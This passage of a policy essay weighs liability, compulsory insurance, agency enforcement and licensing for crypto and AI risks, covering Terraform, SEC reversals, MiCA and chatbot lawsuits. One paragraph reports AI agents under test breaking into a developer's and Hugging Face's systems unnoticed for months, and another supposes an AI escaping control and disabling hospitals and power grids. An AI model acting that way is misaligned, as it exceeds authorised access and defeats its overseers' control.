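Terraform's investors fared worse, losing over $40 billion when TerraUSD and LUNA crashed in May 2022, according to *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. At their peak that spring, the two cryptocurrencies were together worth more than $50 billion. Do Kwon, Terraform's co-founder, pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced in December 2025 to 15 years in prison. The court ordered him to forfeit about $19 million.

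The SEC had won its own case in 2024, when a jury took less than two hours to find Terraform and Kwon liable for fraud. In the settlement that followed, Terraform agreed to give up about $3.6 billion in gains and to pay $467 million in interest and a $420 million penalty, and Kwon agreed to contribute just over $200 million (SEC, *Terraform and Kwon to Pay $4.5 Billion Following Fraud Verdict*, 2024).

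Terraform was already bankrupt by then, so it could not pay most of those billions. The SEC agreed to wait until the company had dealt with investors' claims, and was unlikely to collect much, if anything, according to Blockhead's *Singapore-Based Terraform Labs Greenlit for Bankruptcy Wind-Down Following SEC Settlement* (2024). The company expected to pay out between $184.5 million and $442.2 million in total, according to The Block's *Terraform Labs gets sign off from US bankruptcy judge* (2024). Even the higher figure is only about 1 per cent of the $40 billion in losses. That $40 billion is a fall in market value, and many holders had bought their tokens below the peak price, but the gap is very large on any reasonable measure.

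Terraform had looked much richer before the crash. A good part of its wealth was in its own tokens, which became nearly worthless in the same crash that created its liabilities. Shavell's formula treats a company's assets as fixed, but in a case like this they shrink just when victims need them.

There had also been a warning in May 2021, when TerraUSD fell below 92 cents and Terraform's system for holding it at a dollar failed to bring it back. Kwon secretly arranged for a trading firm to buy large amounts of the token, then told the public that the system had worked. When the system failed again a year later, the market for the token was about nine times larger. Few people had lost money in 2021, so few had a reason to sue. A duty to report the failure might have stopped the scheme while it was still small.

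Terraform has no money left, so its creditors are seeking it from other firms. The administrator winding up the company sued Jump Trading for $4 billion, alleging that it profited from the collapse and helped speed it up (Bloomberg Law's *Jump Trading Faces $4 Billion Terraform Administrator Suit* (2025)). In a separate suit, the administrator accuses another trading firm, Jane Street, of using inside information. Jane Street denies it and says the administrator wants it to "foot the bill for a fraud" that Terraform committed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Seeks Dismissal of Terraform Insider-Trading Suit* (2026). Investors have also sued Jump, and a judge has let most of their case go ahead, as Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims* reports. These suits may eventually recover much more than Terraform could have paid.

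Financial losses can at least be repaid. FTX's customers got dollars back, though late and at an unfavorable exchange rate, and $40 billion would nearly cover the losses of Terraform's investors. Money could not repair some of the harms that people fear from AI.

### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that the chatbot's replies reinforced his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI released the model without enough safety testing. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT pointed him towards help more than 100 times.

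An earlier case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot from Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of his mother's suit go ahead. The judge declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech, and she allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. The settlements spared the families a trial, but no jury decided what a chatbot company owes a vulnerable teenager.

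Liability suits harms of this kind fairly well. OpenAI holds records of its users' conversations and knows far more than any regulator about how its models respond to someone in distress. It can also afford to compensate a family. AI developers have survived much larger payouts, including the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors whose books it had copied.

A more serious problem is that companies may escape lawsuits. Adam Raine's parents found the conversations on his phone, but other families may never look. Suicide also usually has several causes, so a company can nearly always argue that something else was to blame. However, a saved conversation is much better evidence than most pollution victims have.

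The suits seem to have changed how companies behave. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Bad publicity and political pressure probably contributed, and it is hard to separate their effects from the threat of damages. The changes came after the deaths, which is normal when liability is applied to a new product, because companies learn from the early cases which harms they could be held liable for.

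### Harms too large to pay for

If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, or an AI system escaped its developer's control and shut down a country's hospitals and power grid, the developer might be unable to pay for all the harm, or might escape suit. Both are reasons against relying on liability, and it is less clear that the developer knows most about the risk. Liability would still be less expensive to run, because courts have no work to do unless the catastrophe happens, but that saving is small compared with the possible harm.

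The harm could easily exceed what even the largest developers can pay. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, well above the $111 billion in the worked example, and Google's parent company is worth far more. Shareholders have a real reason to be careful, because they could lose that value. But a company's market value depends mostly on expected future profits. After a catastrophe that value would collapse, as the value of Terraform's tokens did, and the victims could not collect it. The developer's incentive to be careful would also rise and fall with the stock market, although the danger of its models would not. The harm could also exceed $500 billion. The Covid pandemic, for example, cost the world economy trillions.

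Victims may also never find out whose model was involved. An attacker could have used an open-weight model on a private computer, or several models from different companies. Even a developer can be slow to understand what its own systems have done. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand it until an audit in July. They worked for the company and had the logs, which an outside victim would not have.

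When courts cannot tell which of several companies caused an injury, they can sometimes divide the damages according to how likely each was to be responsible. Some courts did this with the makers of a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it. For a drug, market share gives a rough guide to that likelihood, but nobody has a comparable figure for how likely each AI model is to help with an attack.

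Some harms would also be impossible to compensate. Money can support a family after a death, but it cannot help the dead. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can block or limit it beforehand. They are discussing who inside and outside a company can stop a release, but the same reasoning applies to damages. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts or the developer, no one would be left to collect damages or pay them.

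Competition further weakens a developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose the precaution in the worked example also delays the release by two months, and the developer loses $4 billion in sales to its rivals. The precaution now costs the developer $5 billion, more than the $4.5 billion it could save even if it had to pay for all the harm. Society loses little from the delay, because customers buy a similar product from a rival.

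### The case for relying on liability anyway

Defenders of liability can accept most of this and still doubt that regulators would do better. The people who train a model know what data it learned from, which tests it failed and how hard they looked for problems. A regulator would have to learn this from them, and by the time it wrote its rules, they might describe last year's models. A rule written in 2023 would probably have been about chatbots that answer questions, and would have been little use for overseeing agents that work for a day without supervision.

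A mistaken rule can be worse than a late one. It may force every developer to pay for a test that catches nothing, and it gives a company that passed the test an excuse when something goes wrong. Liability lets developers choose how to prevent harm, so a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adopt a better safeguard as soon as it appears, without waiting for a public comment period.

Under strict liability, the government needs to know even less. Shavell points out in his 2005 survey that a court only has to measure the harm, whereas a regulator or a judge applying the negligence rule has to know which precautions were worth their cost. Lobbying can also sway regulators, and the companies with the most to gain from a badly drafted rule can afford the best lobbyists.

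I find this argument convincing for harms that developers can pay for. It is weaker for catastrophes, partly because developers' advantage in knowledge is narrower than it looks. They know their models, but an intelligence agency may know more about who is trying to misuse them. In Shavell's model, companies that underestimate a danger the government understands better take even less care than their limited assets alone would lead them to take.

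In the worked example, a developer that wrongly believes its model is ten times safer than it is will think the precaution cuts the risk by only 0.09 percentage points. It would spend the $1 billion only if it stood to lose more than $1.1 trillion. That is more than twice the harm, so it would skip the precaution even if it could pay for the harm in full and knew that victims would sue.

### Strict liability and damages for near misses

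The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has done the most to work out how tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, could deal with catastrophic AI risk. In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed treating the development of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that developers would be strictly liable for any resulting harm.

Shavell (2018) gives general reasons for strict liability that fit AI well. When carelessness is hard to prove, as with drivers who text, people who would pay only if found negligent can expect to escape liability. Strict liability also makes people consider how often to do something dangerous, as well as how carefully. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still have to ask whether to release the model at all. A revised EU directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, goes some way towards strict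 liability. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, although victims still have to show that the product was defective.

Strict liability makes it easier to win a case but doesn't increase the amount a developer can pay. Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When a model causes a small accident of a kind that could have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it did.

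Suppose that for every $500 billion catastrophe there are likely to be 100 small accidents with the same cause. The developer with $50 billion would leave $450 billion of the catastrophe unpaid. Adding $4.5 billion to the bill for each small accident covers that shortfall in advance, in amounts the developer can afford. If the precaution reduces small accidents by the same proportion as catastrophes, it now saves the developer $4.5 billion on average, so the developer takes it.

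Punitive damages for near misses are a clever idea and would have suited Terraform in 2021. But a court would have to estimate how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, and nobody knows the right number for AI. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and adding $4.5 billion to a $10 million accident would be 450 times. Congress could avoid that case law by creating a fine instead, but setting the fine would require the same estimate.

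Heavy penalties for near misses also give companies a reason to hide them, as Kwon hid his. Aviation regulators do almost the opposite, protecting pilots who promptly report many kinds of mistakes. A near-miss penalty would probably need to come with a separate duty to report near misses and a heavier penalty for hiding them. Some catastrophes might also come without any smaller accident first.

### Compulsory insurance

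Many countries require drivers to carry insurance because an ordinary driver cannot pay for a serious injury. A similar requirement could make an AI developer financially responsible for harm that exceeds its assets. In the worked example, an insurer that covered the whole $500 billion would charge at least $5 billion without the precaution and about $0.5 billion with it. The developer would spend $1 billion on the precaution to save $4.5 billion on its premium.

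No insurer could write that policy. In 2025, all the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had only a little over $700 billion in capital between them. But a smaller policy would be enough. A developer with $50 billion of its own would reach the $111 billion threshold with about $61 billion of cover, as long as the premium reflected its precautions. Even that is far beyond today's market. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover for AI risks of up to $300 million, and several large insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

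The price also helps only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Shavell warns that when insurers cannot observe precautions, forcing companies to buy cover may make them less careful because the insurer will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. In some cases, banning insurance could be better than requiring it.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. The paper's conclusions about AI are forecasts based on economic theory and the record of insurers in other industries.

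Insurers can help most when a company's incentive to be careful is already weak. The company may be unable to pay for the harm, expect a government bailout, be racing its competitors or have overly optimistic leaders. Trout finds several of these problems in frontier AI. Insurers add less when a product mainly injures its own buyers, since customers who hear about the danger will leave anyway. They can add most with catastrophes that hurt bystanders, who can't pressure the company by refusing to buy its product.

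Whether insurers reduce the harm depends on what they do after selling the policy. Good insurers inspect their customers, charge careless customers more, refuse to cover the worst and pay for safety research. Others underprice the risk to win business, or assess customers with only a checklist. Some have advised customers to keep damaging information hidden. Many scholars find cyber insurance discouraging because insurers spent years competing for customers without learning much about which security measures worked.

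Trout therefore rejects a broad requirement to buy ordinary liability insurance, and proposes a narrow one for catastrophic risks. The few leading developers would buy it from one specialist insurer, preferably a mutual that they owned together. Because no rival could undercut it, the insurer could insist on proper precautions, and each member of a mutual would have a reason to watch the others. A developer could not satisfy the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone, because the money at risk would still be its own. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires the cover.

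American nuclear power has used a similar arrangement since 1957. Each plant's operator has to buy private insurance, now about $500 million, and all the operators promise to contribute if an accident costs more. The pool comes to roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at around that amount. The insurers inspect plants, but so does a federal regulator that can refuse or withdraw a licence, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance.

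A mandate like this also involves many of the decisions that supporters of liability hoped to avoid. Someone has to decide in advance which developers need cover, how much they need and which insurers are sound enough to provide it. If a developer cannot get a policy, the requirement works as a ban.

In Shavell's model, it is usually best to combine regulation and liability when liability is imperfect but still has some force. The regulator sets a minimum standard, and the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. Because lawsuits also deter harm, the standard can be lower than it would have to be alone, and a mistake in setting it matters less. This combination might work for chatbots and teenagers, but it is less reassuring for a harm ten times larger than the developer can pay. Liability is then so weak that, in the model, no company does more than the standard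 requires, and everyone's safety depends on the regulator having set it high enough.

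## What happens when the government changes

The threat of a penalty deters a company less if the company expects the next government to drop the case. The SEC's lawsuit against Ripple lasted more than four and a half years, and any case that long spans at least one presidential election. Much of the crypto industry benefited from waiting. By the end of May 2025, the SEC had dropped its suits against both Coinbase and Binance without having lost either.

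### Why a lawsuit is easy to drop

An agency that wants to repeal a rule usually has to invite public comment again and defend its reasons in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's attempt to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because officials had not explained the change properly. Dropping a lawsuit is much simpler. Under federal court rules, a case ends once both sides sign a document saying so. The judge doesn't have to approve, the public has no chance to comment, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* outsiders can rarely challenge a decision not to enforce.

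The SEC and Coinbase filed such a document on 27 February 2025. The SEC (2025) said its decision did not rest "on any assessment of the merits". Seven weeks earlier the trial judge had allowed Coinbase to appeal before trial, according to Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift*. The dismissal ended the chance that the appeals court would settle whether buying a token on an exchange can be a securities transaction, the point that had divided Judges Torres and Rakoff. It left one trial judge's opinion, mostly in the SEC's favour, which binds no other court. Seward & Kissel's *Reversal of Fortune* asked what the SEC would do if judges in private lawsuits kept reading the law that way.

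The SEC dropped the Coinbase case "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the same claims again. A future chairman could still sue Coinbase over what it does later.

The Ripple case was harder to undo because Judge Torres had already entered a final judgment. In May 2025 the SEC and Ripple agreed to cut the $125 million penalty to $50 million and asked her to lift her order against future violations. She refused, ruling that the two sides could not cancel a court's judgment by agreement. When they dropped their appeals that August, the full penalty and the order remained in force.

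### The reversal of 2025

Gary Gensler left the SEC on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration. The next day the acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a Crypto Task Force under Hester Peirce, the commissioner who had dissented from many of the agency's crypto cases. Uyeda led a three-member commission until Paul Atkins took over on 21 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025). The SEC paused its Binance suit in February and dismissed it in May. It also closed investigations that had not reached court. One involved the trading app Robinhood, whose crypto business had received a Wells notice nine months earlier, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2025* (2025).

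CoinDesk's *Where All the SEC Cases Are* counted more than a dozen cases that the SEC had dropped or paused by late March. A fuller count by the New York Times in December 2025 found that the SEC had inherited 23 active crypto cases and pulled back in 14 of them, according to Benzinga's *Trump-Appointed SEC Chair Leads Crypto Policy Pivot, But Not Everyone's A Fan*. The SEC dismissed seven of the 14 outright, and in the other seven it froze the case, offered a favourable settlement or conceded, according to Yellow's *SEC Dropped 60% of Crypto Cases After Trump Returned to Office*. The Times compared the 14 with a dismissal rate of 4 per cent for the agency's other cases. It is fairer to compare that rate with the seven outright dismissals, which are 30 per cent of the 23 inherited cases, but the gap is still very wide.

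Agencies often change priorities after an election, but usually by changing which new cases they bring. *Recent Dismissals Offer Insights into SEC's Current Enforcement Strategy* (Stewart, Klein and Liu, 2025) calls the SEC's dismissals of crypto cases "without recent precedent", because the agency normally abandons a case it has filed only when the facts or the law have changed. In June the SEC also dropped three cases outside crypto, against unregistered securities dealers (Holland & Knight, 2025).

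The SEC also brought fewer new crypto cases. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration* counts 13 in 2025, down from 33 the year before. Gensler brought five of the 13 before he left, and the other eight all alleged fraud. Some of the fall reflects a smaller agency, since new SEC cases overall fell by 27 per cent in the financial year to September 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* (2026). Cornerstone also reports that crypto penalties fell to $142 million, less than 3 per cent of the 2024 figure. That comparison exaggerates the change, because most of the 2024 total was the Terraform settlement, which the SEC had little hope of collecting.

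The Justice Department changed course on 7 April 2025, when Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche sent prosecutors a memo titled "Ending Regulation by Prosecution". According to Cohen, Wible and colleagues in *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets*, the memo told them to stop bringing cases that had "the effect of superimposing regulatory frameworks on digital assets". It left questions such as whether a token was a security to the regulators. Steptoe's *Deputy Attorney General Memorandum Ending Regulation by Prosecution* quotes Blanche calling the previous strategy "ill conceived and poorly executed". Prosecutors could still charge fraud and the use of crypto for terrorism or drug trafficking, and lawyers at Pillsbury thought the practical effect might be limited. Roman Storm's conviction four months later, on the kind of charge the memo discouraged, gives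 their view some support.

Trump also pardoned defendants whom courts had already sentenced. In March 2025 he pardoned BitMEX's three founders, their early employee Gregory Dwyer and the company itself, two months after a judge had imposed a second $100 million penalty on the company. In October he pardoned Changpeng Zhao, who had served four months in prison. A later president cannot revoke a pardon, but can reopen an investigation or rewrite a policy.

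### What replaced the lawsuits

The SEC began with informal guidance. On the day it dropped the Coinbase suit, its staff said meme coins, tokens that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble, were generally not securities. The staff later made similar statements about stablecoins and several ways of earning rewards for helping to run a blockchain. In March 2026, the SEC and the CFTC issued the joint interpretation that took ether and XRP out of securities law.

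On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed formal rules, called Regulation Crypto Assets, in a 402-page document. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Proposes ‘Regulation Crypto Assets,’ Creating Tailored Crypto Offering Exemptions* describes this as the agency's first formal attempt at a system designed for token sales. According to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026), a new project could raise up to $5 million over four years without registering its tokens, and a larger one could raise up to $75 million a year under stricter conditions. The $5 million exemption develops one that Peirce suggested in 2020.

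The proposal would also let a developer take its tokens outside the Howey test by certifying that it had finished the work it promised to buyers, or had permanently stopped. The tokens would then no longer be part of an investment contract, because buyers would no longer be relying on the developer's efforts. The rules would also override state registration requirements for these offerings, removing some of the overlap that let Oregon sue Coinbase after the SEC had dropped its own case.

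The agencies moved faster once the CLARITY Act stalled in a Senate vote on 15 September. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he assumed the bill was dead but that the industry had "another path" through the SEC and the CFTC, according to International Business Times' *The CLARITY Act Failed In The Senate* (2026). Two days after the vote, the SEC issued a five-year exemption for tokenised stocks, which are blockchain tokens that represent company shares. The exemption lets some crypto projects support trading in these tokens without registering as exchanges or dealers, according to Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*.

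On 5 October the CFTC proposed a way to supervise some spot exchanges. Congress has never given the agency general authority over these exchanges, but the agency can regulate trading in which ordinary customers borrow to buy a commodity. Lang and Shakil (2026), in *US commodities regulator proposes new federal crypto oversight rules*, explain that an exchange offering such loans could register as a "crypto asset market" and follow one set of federal rules instead of many state ones. It would have to guard against price manipulation, prove that it held enough reserves, and route customers' trades through registered brokers. An exchange could instead keep its state licences.

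Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight* calls this a "creative use" of a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law passed after the financial crisis. Crypto companies had accused Gensler's SEC of reading an old statute in a similarly creative way. The CFTC, by contrast, published its reading as a proposal and is taking comments until 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026). But a court could still strike down the rule, because a rule cannot give an agency power that Congress withheld.

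### Would the new policy survive another change?

A later government would find some of these measures much easier to undo than others.

| Measure | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|
| Staff statements on meme coins and other tokens | The staff withdraw them |
| Joint interpretation of March 2026 | The agencies publish a new one, without public comment |
| Exemption for tokenised stocks | The SEC revokes it, or lets it expire in 2031 |
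| Regulation Crypto Assets, if the SEC adopts it | The SEC repeals it after public comment and defends its reasons in court |
| CFTC plan for spot exchanges, if adopted | The CFTC does the same, or stops defending the rule against a lawsuit |
| The 2025 stablecoin law | Congress passes another law |

The SEC has already taken the shortcut of declining to defend a rule in court. In 2024, under Gensler, it adopted a rule that widened the definition of a securities dealer, and a federal judge in Texas struck it down that November. The agency appealed, but its new leadership dropped the appeal within weeks of taking over, as DL News' *Crypto critic laments ‘SEC funeral’ as Gensler’s enforcement unit closes* reports. A written rule is therefore safest once it has survived its first court challenge.

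The Securities Act protects anyone who acted in good faith under an SEC rule, even if the agency later repeals the rule or a court declares it invalid. Staff statements don't give this protection. A company that sold tokens relying on one could face a lawsuit after 2029, because the SEC generally has five years to seek penalties. The company would have a strong fair notice argument, but it might have to spend years in court making it.

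When Atkins proposed the new rules, he acknowledged that only legislation could stop a "future rogue regulator" from unwinding them, according to a statement quoted by Charltons Quantum. Such a regulator could now take over faster, because the Supreme Court upheld Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner in June 2026. If the same reasoning covers the SEC, the next president could replace all its members at once without waiting for their terms to end.

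The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 can question the agencies and limit their budgets, but Trump could veto any bill to overturn the rules. Experts quoted in Liberal TR Haber's *Tokenization and stablecoins may weather Democrats' sweep* (2026) expected tougher oversight and were unsure how long the rules would last. The rules will face a more serious test if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. By then banks and stock exchanges may have built businesses that depend on the rules and would lobby to keep them.

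### What crypto's political money bought

Fairshake is a network of political committees funded mainly by Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections, and about nine in ten of the candidates it backed won. Many were running in safe seats, so that success rate means little. It spent its largest single sum, about $40 million, on defeating Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven.

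Fairshake spent even more in 2026, about $169.5 million, and again won most of its races. But it lost the most important one, according to *8 Questions I'm Watching Right Now* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026). It spent more than $24 million against Brown, who was running for Ohio's other Senate seat, and he won. That was less than it spent against him in 2024, but the different results suggest that the national mood mattered more than the advertising in both years.

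The network also spent nothing on the presidential race, and it was the president's appointees who reversed the SEC's course. Trump had promised at a bitcoin conference in July 2024 to fire Gensler, so voters could know what he intended. Fairshake's money more plausibly influenced Congress, where members of both parties had seen what happened to Brown. In 2025, 18 Senate Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law that the industry wanted. Fear of Fairshake could explain their votes, but some may simply have thought stablecoins needed rules. Any such fear did not stop Democrats from blocking the CLARITY Act a year later.

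The suspicion of favouritism at the SEC is better supported. The Times found that eight of the 14 eased cases involved defendants with known ties to Trump or his family's businesses, while none of the nine untouched cases did. It found no direct evidence that anyone had used such ties to influence a case, and the SEC said favouritism "had nothing to do with" its decisions. Another explanation is possible, because many of these cases were about registration, which the SEC's new leadership doubted the law required.

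This explains the Coinbase dismissal well, but it is less convincing for Justin Sun, a crypto entrepreneur whom the SEC had accused of fraud. Sun bought $75 million of tokens from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, and in February 2025 he and the SEC asked a judge to pause his case. Zhao's pardon raises a similar question. An Emirati state-backed firm had used World Liberty's stablecoin to pay for a $2 billion stake in Binance, and this payment benefited the Trump family. The White House said that Zhao was a victim of President Biden's "war on cryptocurrency". The payment is public knowledge, but any link to the pardon is an inference.

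### AI companies as donors

Some of the people behind Fairshake have tried to do in AI policy what it did in crypto. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 and had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It wants one light national standard in place of state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's law on frontier models and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

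The large crypto companies mostly wanted the same thing from Washington, while the leading AI developers are funding opposing campaigns. Donations also have not reliably led to lenient treatment. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's main political committee in 2025. In June 2026, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners.

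### Reversals in AI policy

Federal AI policy has changed direction at least as quickly as crypto policy. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

The Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule a week before Biden left office, to control exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. This was a general rule that companies could read in advance, but it still lasted only four months. Export controls are exempt from the usual requirement for public comment, so officials can withdraw such a rule almost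 as easily as they can drop a lawsuit.

In 2026 the same administration turned towards checking models before release, with a voluntary process in early June and the order against Anthropic days later. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, says the industry had counted on Trump's hands-off approach and was now asking for a "formal process". It says company representatives were afraid to press for answers because the government might impose export controls on them. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained of a "vibes-based system" and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so never hired experts to assess them. Khan was defending his old employer's record, but the trade association that asked for a formal process had no such motive.

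More capable models, not an election, caused this change in policy, and any future administration could face the same pressure. Policy that rests on officials' discretion can therefore change whenever their view of the danger changes. Some of that flexibility is useful, since a government that had promised in 2025 never to check a model would have been in a bad position a year later. But developers and the people who run the tests need time to prepare.

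### Legislatures change their minds too

Defenders of regulation by enforcement can fairly reply that rules written in advance also change. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify and delay them. By May 2026 EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone the toughest of these duties, some of them until 2028, according to the financial law scholar Paech in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*. Paech describes the mood as "regulate, then hesitate". Colorado also passed a broad AI law in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect.

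Delaying the rules also does lasting damage. Paech warns that the EU will exempt many systems already in use when the new deadlines arrive, so companies have more time to release exempt products. A company that rushed to comply by the original date may regret it, like an exchange that delisted a token shortly before the SEC dropped its case.

Still, the postponement differed from the revocation of Biden's order. The European Parliament and the national governments had to agree on it, which took about half a year of public argument, and companies could follow the drafts. The Act remained law, and the delay did not affect its separate duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The EU changed when some companies must comply, while the United States went from reporting duties to almost none, and then to blocking a model, in less than 18 months.

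Statutes have so far lasted longer than agency action in both fields, but there are few of them and most are recent. No president opposed to the GENIUS Act has held office since it passed, and California's and New York's frontier AI laws are too new to provide much evidence. Agency rules can last too, as New York's licensing rule for crypto companies has since 2015.

When a law gives an agency broad power and leaves the details to its leaders, their policy may not outlast them even though the law does. The Securities Act of 1933, the oldest statute discussed here, is an example. In 2025 the GENIUS Act took payment stablecoins from approved issuers out of the 1933 Act's definition of a security, but Congress left the term "investment contract" as it was. Gensler used that term to sue the largest exchanges in the country, his successors read it as a reason to drop the suits, and the next chairman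 could try Gensler's reading again. A legislature that wants AI testing to continue under officials who dislike it would have to write into the statute which models need testing, by what date, and who can sue if the agency does nothing.

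## Advance licensing of crypto firms

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) sets out in 166 pages what a company must do before it sells a token or opens an exchange anywhere in the EU. New York has required crypto businesses to hold a licence since 2015, and in 2025 Congress passed a licensing law for stablecoins. These regimes, along with an older law in Japan, are the best available comparison for the SEC's lawsuits.

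### What MiCA asks of issuers and exchanges

MiCA came into force in June 2023, but its rules began to apply in stages, as EUmonitor's *Regulation 2023/1114* (2023) sets out. The stablecoin rules applied from 30 June 2024 and the rules for exchanges from 30 December 2024.

The issuer of an ordinary token must be a legal entity and must publish a white paper describing the project, the technology, the buyer's rights and the risks. The white paper may not predict the token's price, and it must warn buyers that they could lose all their money. The issuer must send it to a national regulator at least 20 working days before publication and explain why the token is not a stablecoin or a product that other financial laws cover, such as a share.

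The text of MiCA on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, bars regulators from requiring prior approval of the white paper, and the front page must state that no regulator has approved it. After publishing the white paper, the issuer can sell the token throughout the EU. People who buy directly from the issuer have 14 days to change their minds, unless the token already trades on an exchange. If the white paper misled them, they can sue the issuer and its managers, but they must prove that the misleading information influenced their decision. This part of MiCA is closer to Hester Peirce's 2020 proposal than to a licence, because it relies on disclosure before the sale and liability afterwards.

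Exchanges need a licence. Their managers must have relevant experience and a good reputation, and neither the managers nor the major shareholders may have convictions for money laundering. An exchange must hold capital of at least €150,000 or a quarter of its fixed costs for the previous year, whichever is higher, though insurance can replace the capital. It may not use customers' assets for its own purposes, and it must put their cash in a bank by the end of the next business day. Sam Bankman-Fried broke ordinary fraud law when he let Alameda borrow customers' deposits, so another prohibition might not have stopped him. A supervisor who regularly checked where the deposits were would have had a better chance of stopping him.

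A crypto company applies for a licence in one EU country, and that licence works as a "passport" to the others. The company gives its home regulator a list of the countries it wants to serve, and it has to wait at most 15 days before serving them. The regulators in those countries can ask the home regulator to look at the company again, but they don't issue licences of their own. In the United States, an exchange usually has to get licences state by state.

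MiCA left some of the uncertainty that American companies complained about. It excludes tokens that count as financial instruments, a term that EU countries define in slightly different ways, so a European issuer may still need a lawyer to classify its token. But a European token that isn't a financial instrument usually falls under MiCA, whereas an American one fell into the gap between the SEC's authority and the CFTC's. Some rules also arrived late. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/305* (2025), which specifies what a licence application must include, appeared in the EU's Official Journal three months after licensing began. By then Malta had issued several licences.

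### The deadline of 1 July 2026

According to Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations*, companies already operating legally under national rules could continue for up to 18 months while they applied, although each country could shorten that period. The last of these periods ended on 1 July 2026. *Europe's Crypto Reset Is Underway as Venga Joins the First Wave* (Turner, 2026) reports 244 authorised companies on that day, compared with about 3,000 that had held national registrations.

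About 8 per cent of the 3,000 nationally registered companies obtained a licence. The other 2,700 or more include companies that were refused, never applied, merged or were still waiting for an answer, and the figures do not separate these groups. Many national registrations had involved little more than a check on money laundering controls, so some of the 3,000 may have been barely active.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, told unlicensed companies to stop taking new customers immediately. A week before the deadline, ESMA (2026) explained that these companies could only help existing customers sell their tokens or move them elsewhere. Companies that carried on risked fines of €5 million or a percentage of their revenue, and France had signalled that it would bring criminal charges, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

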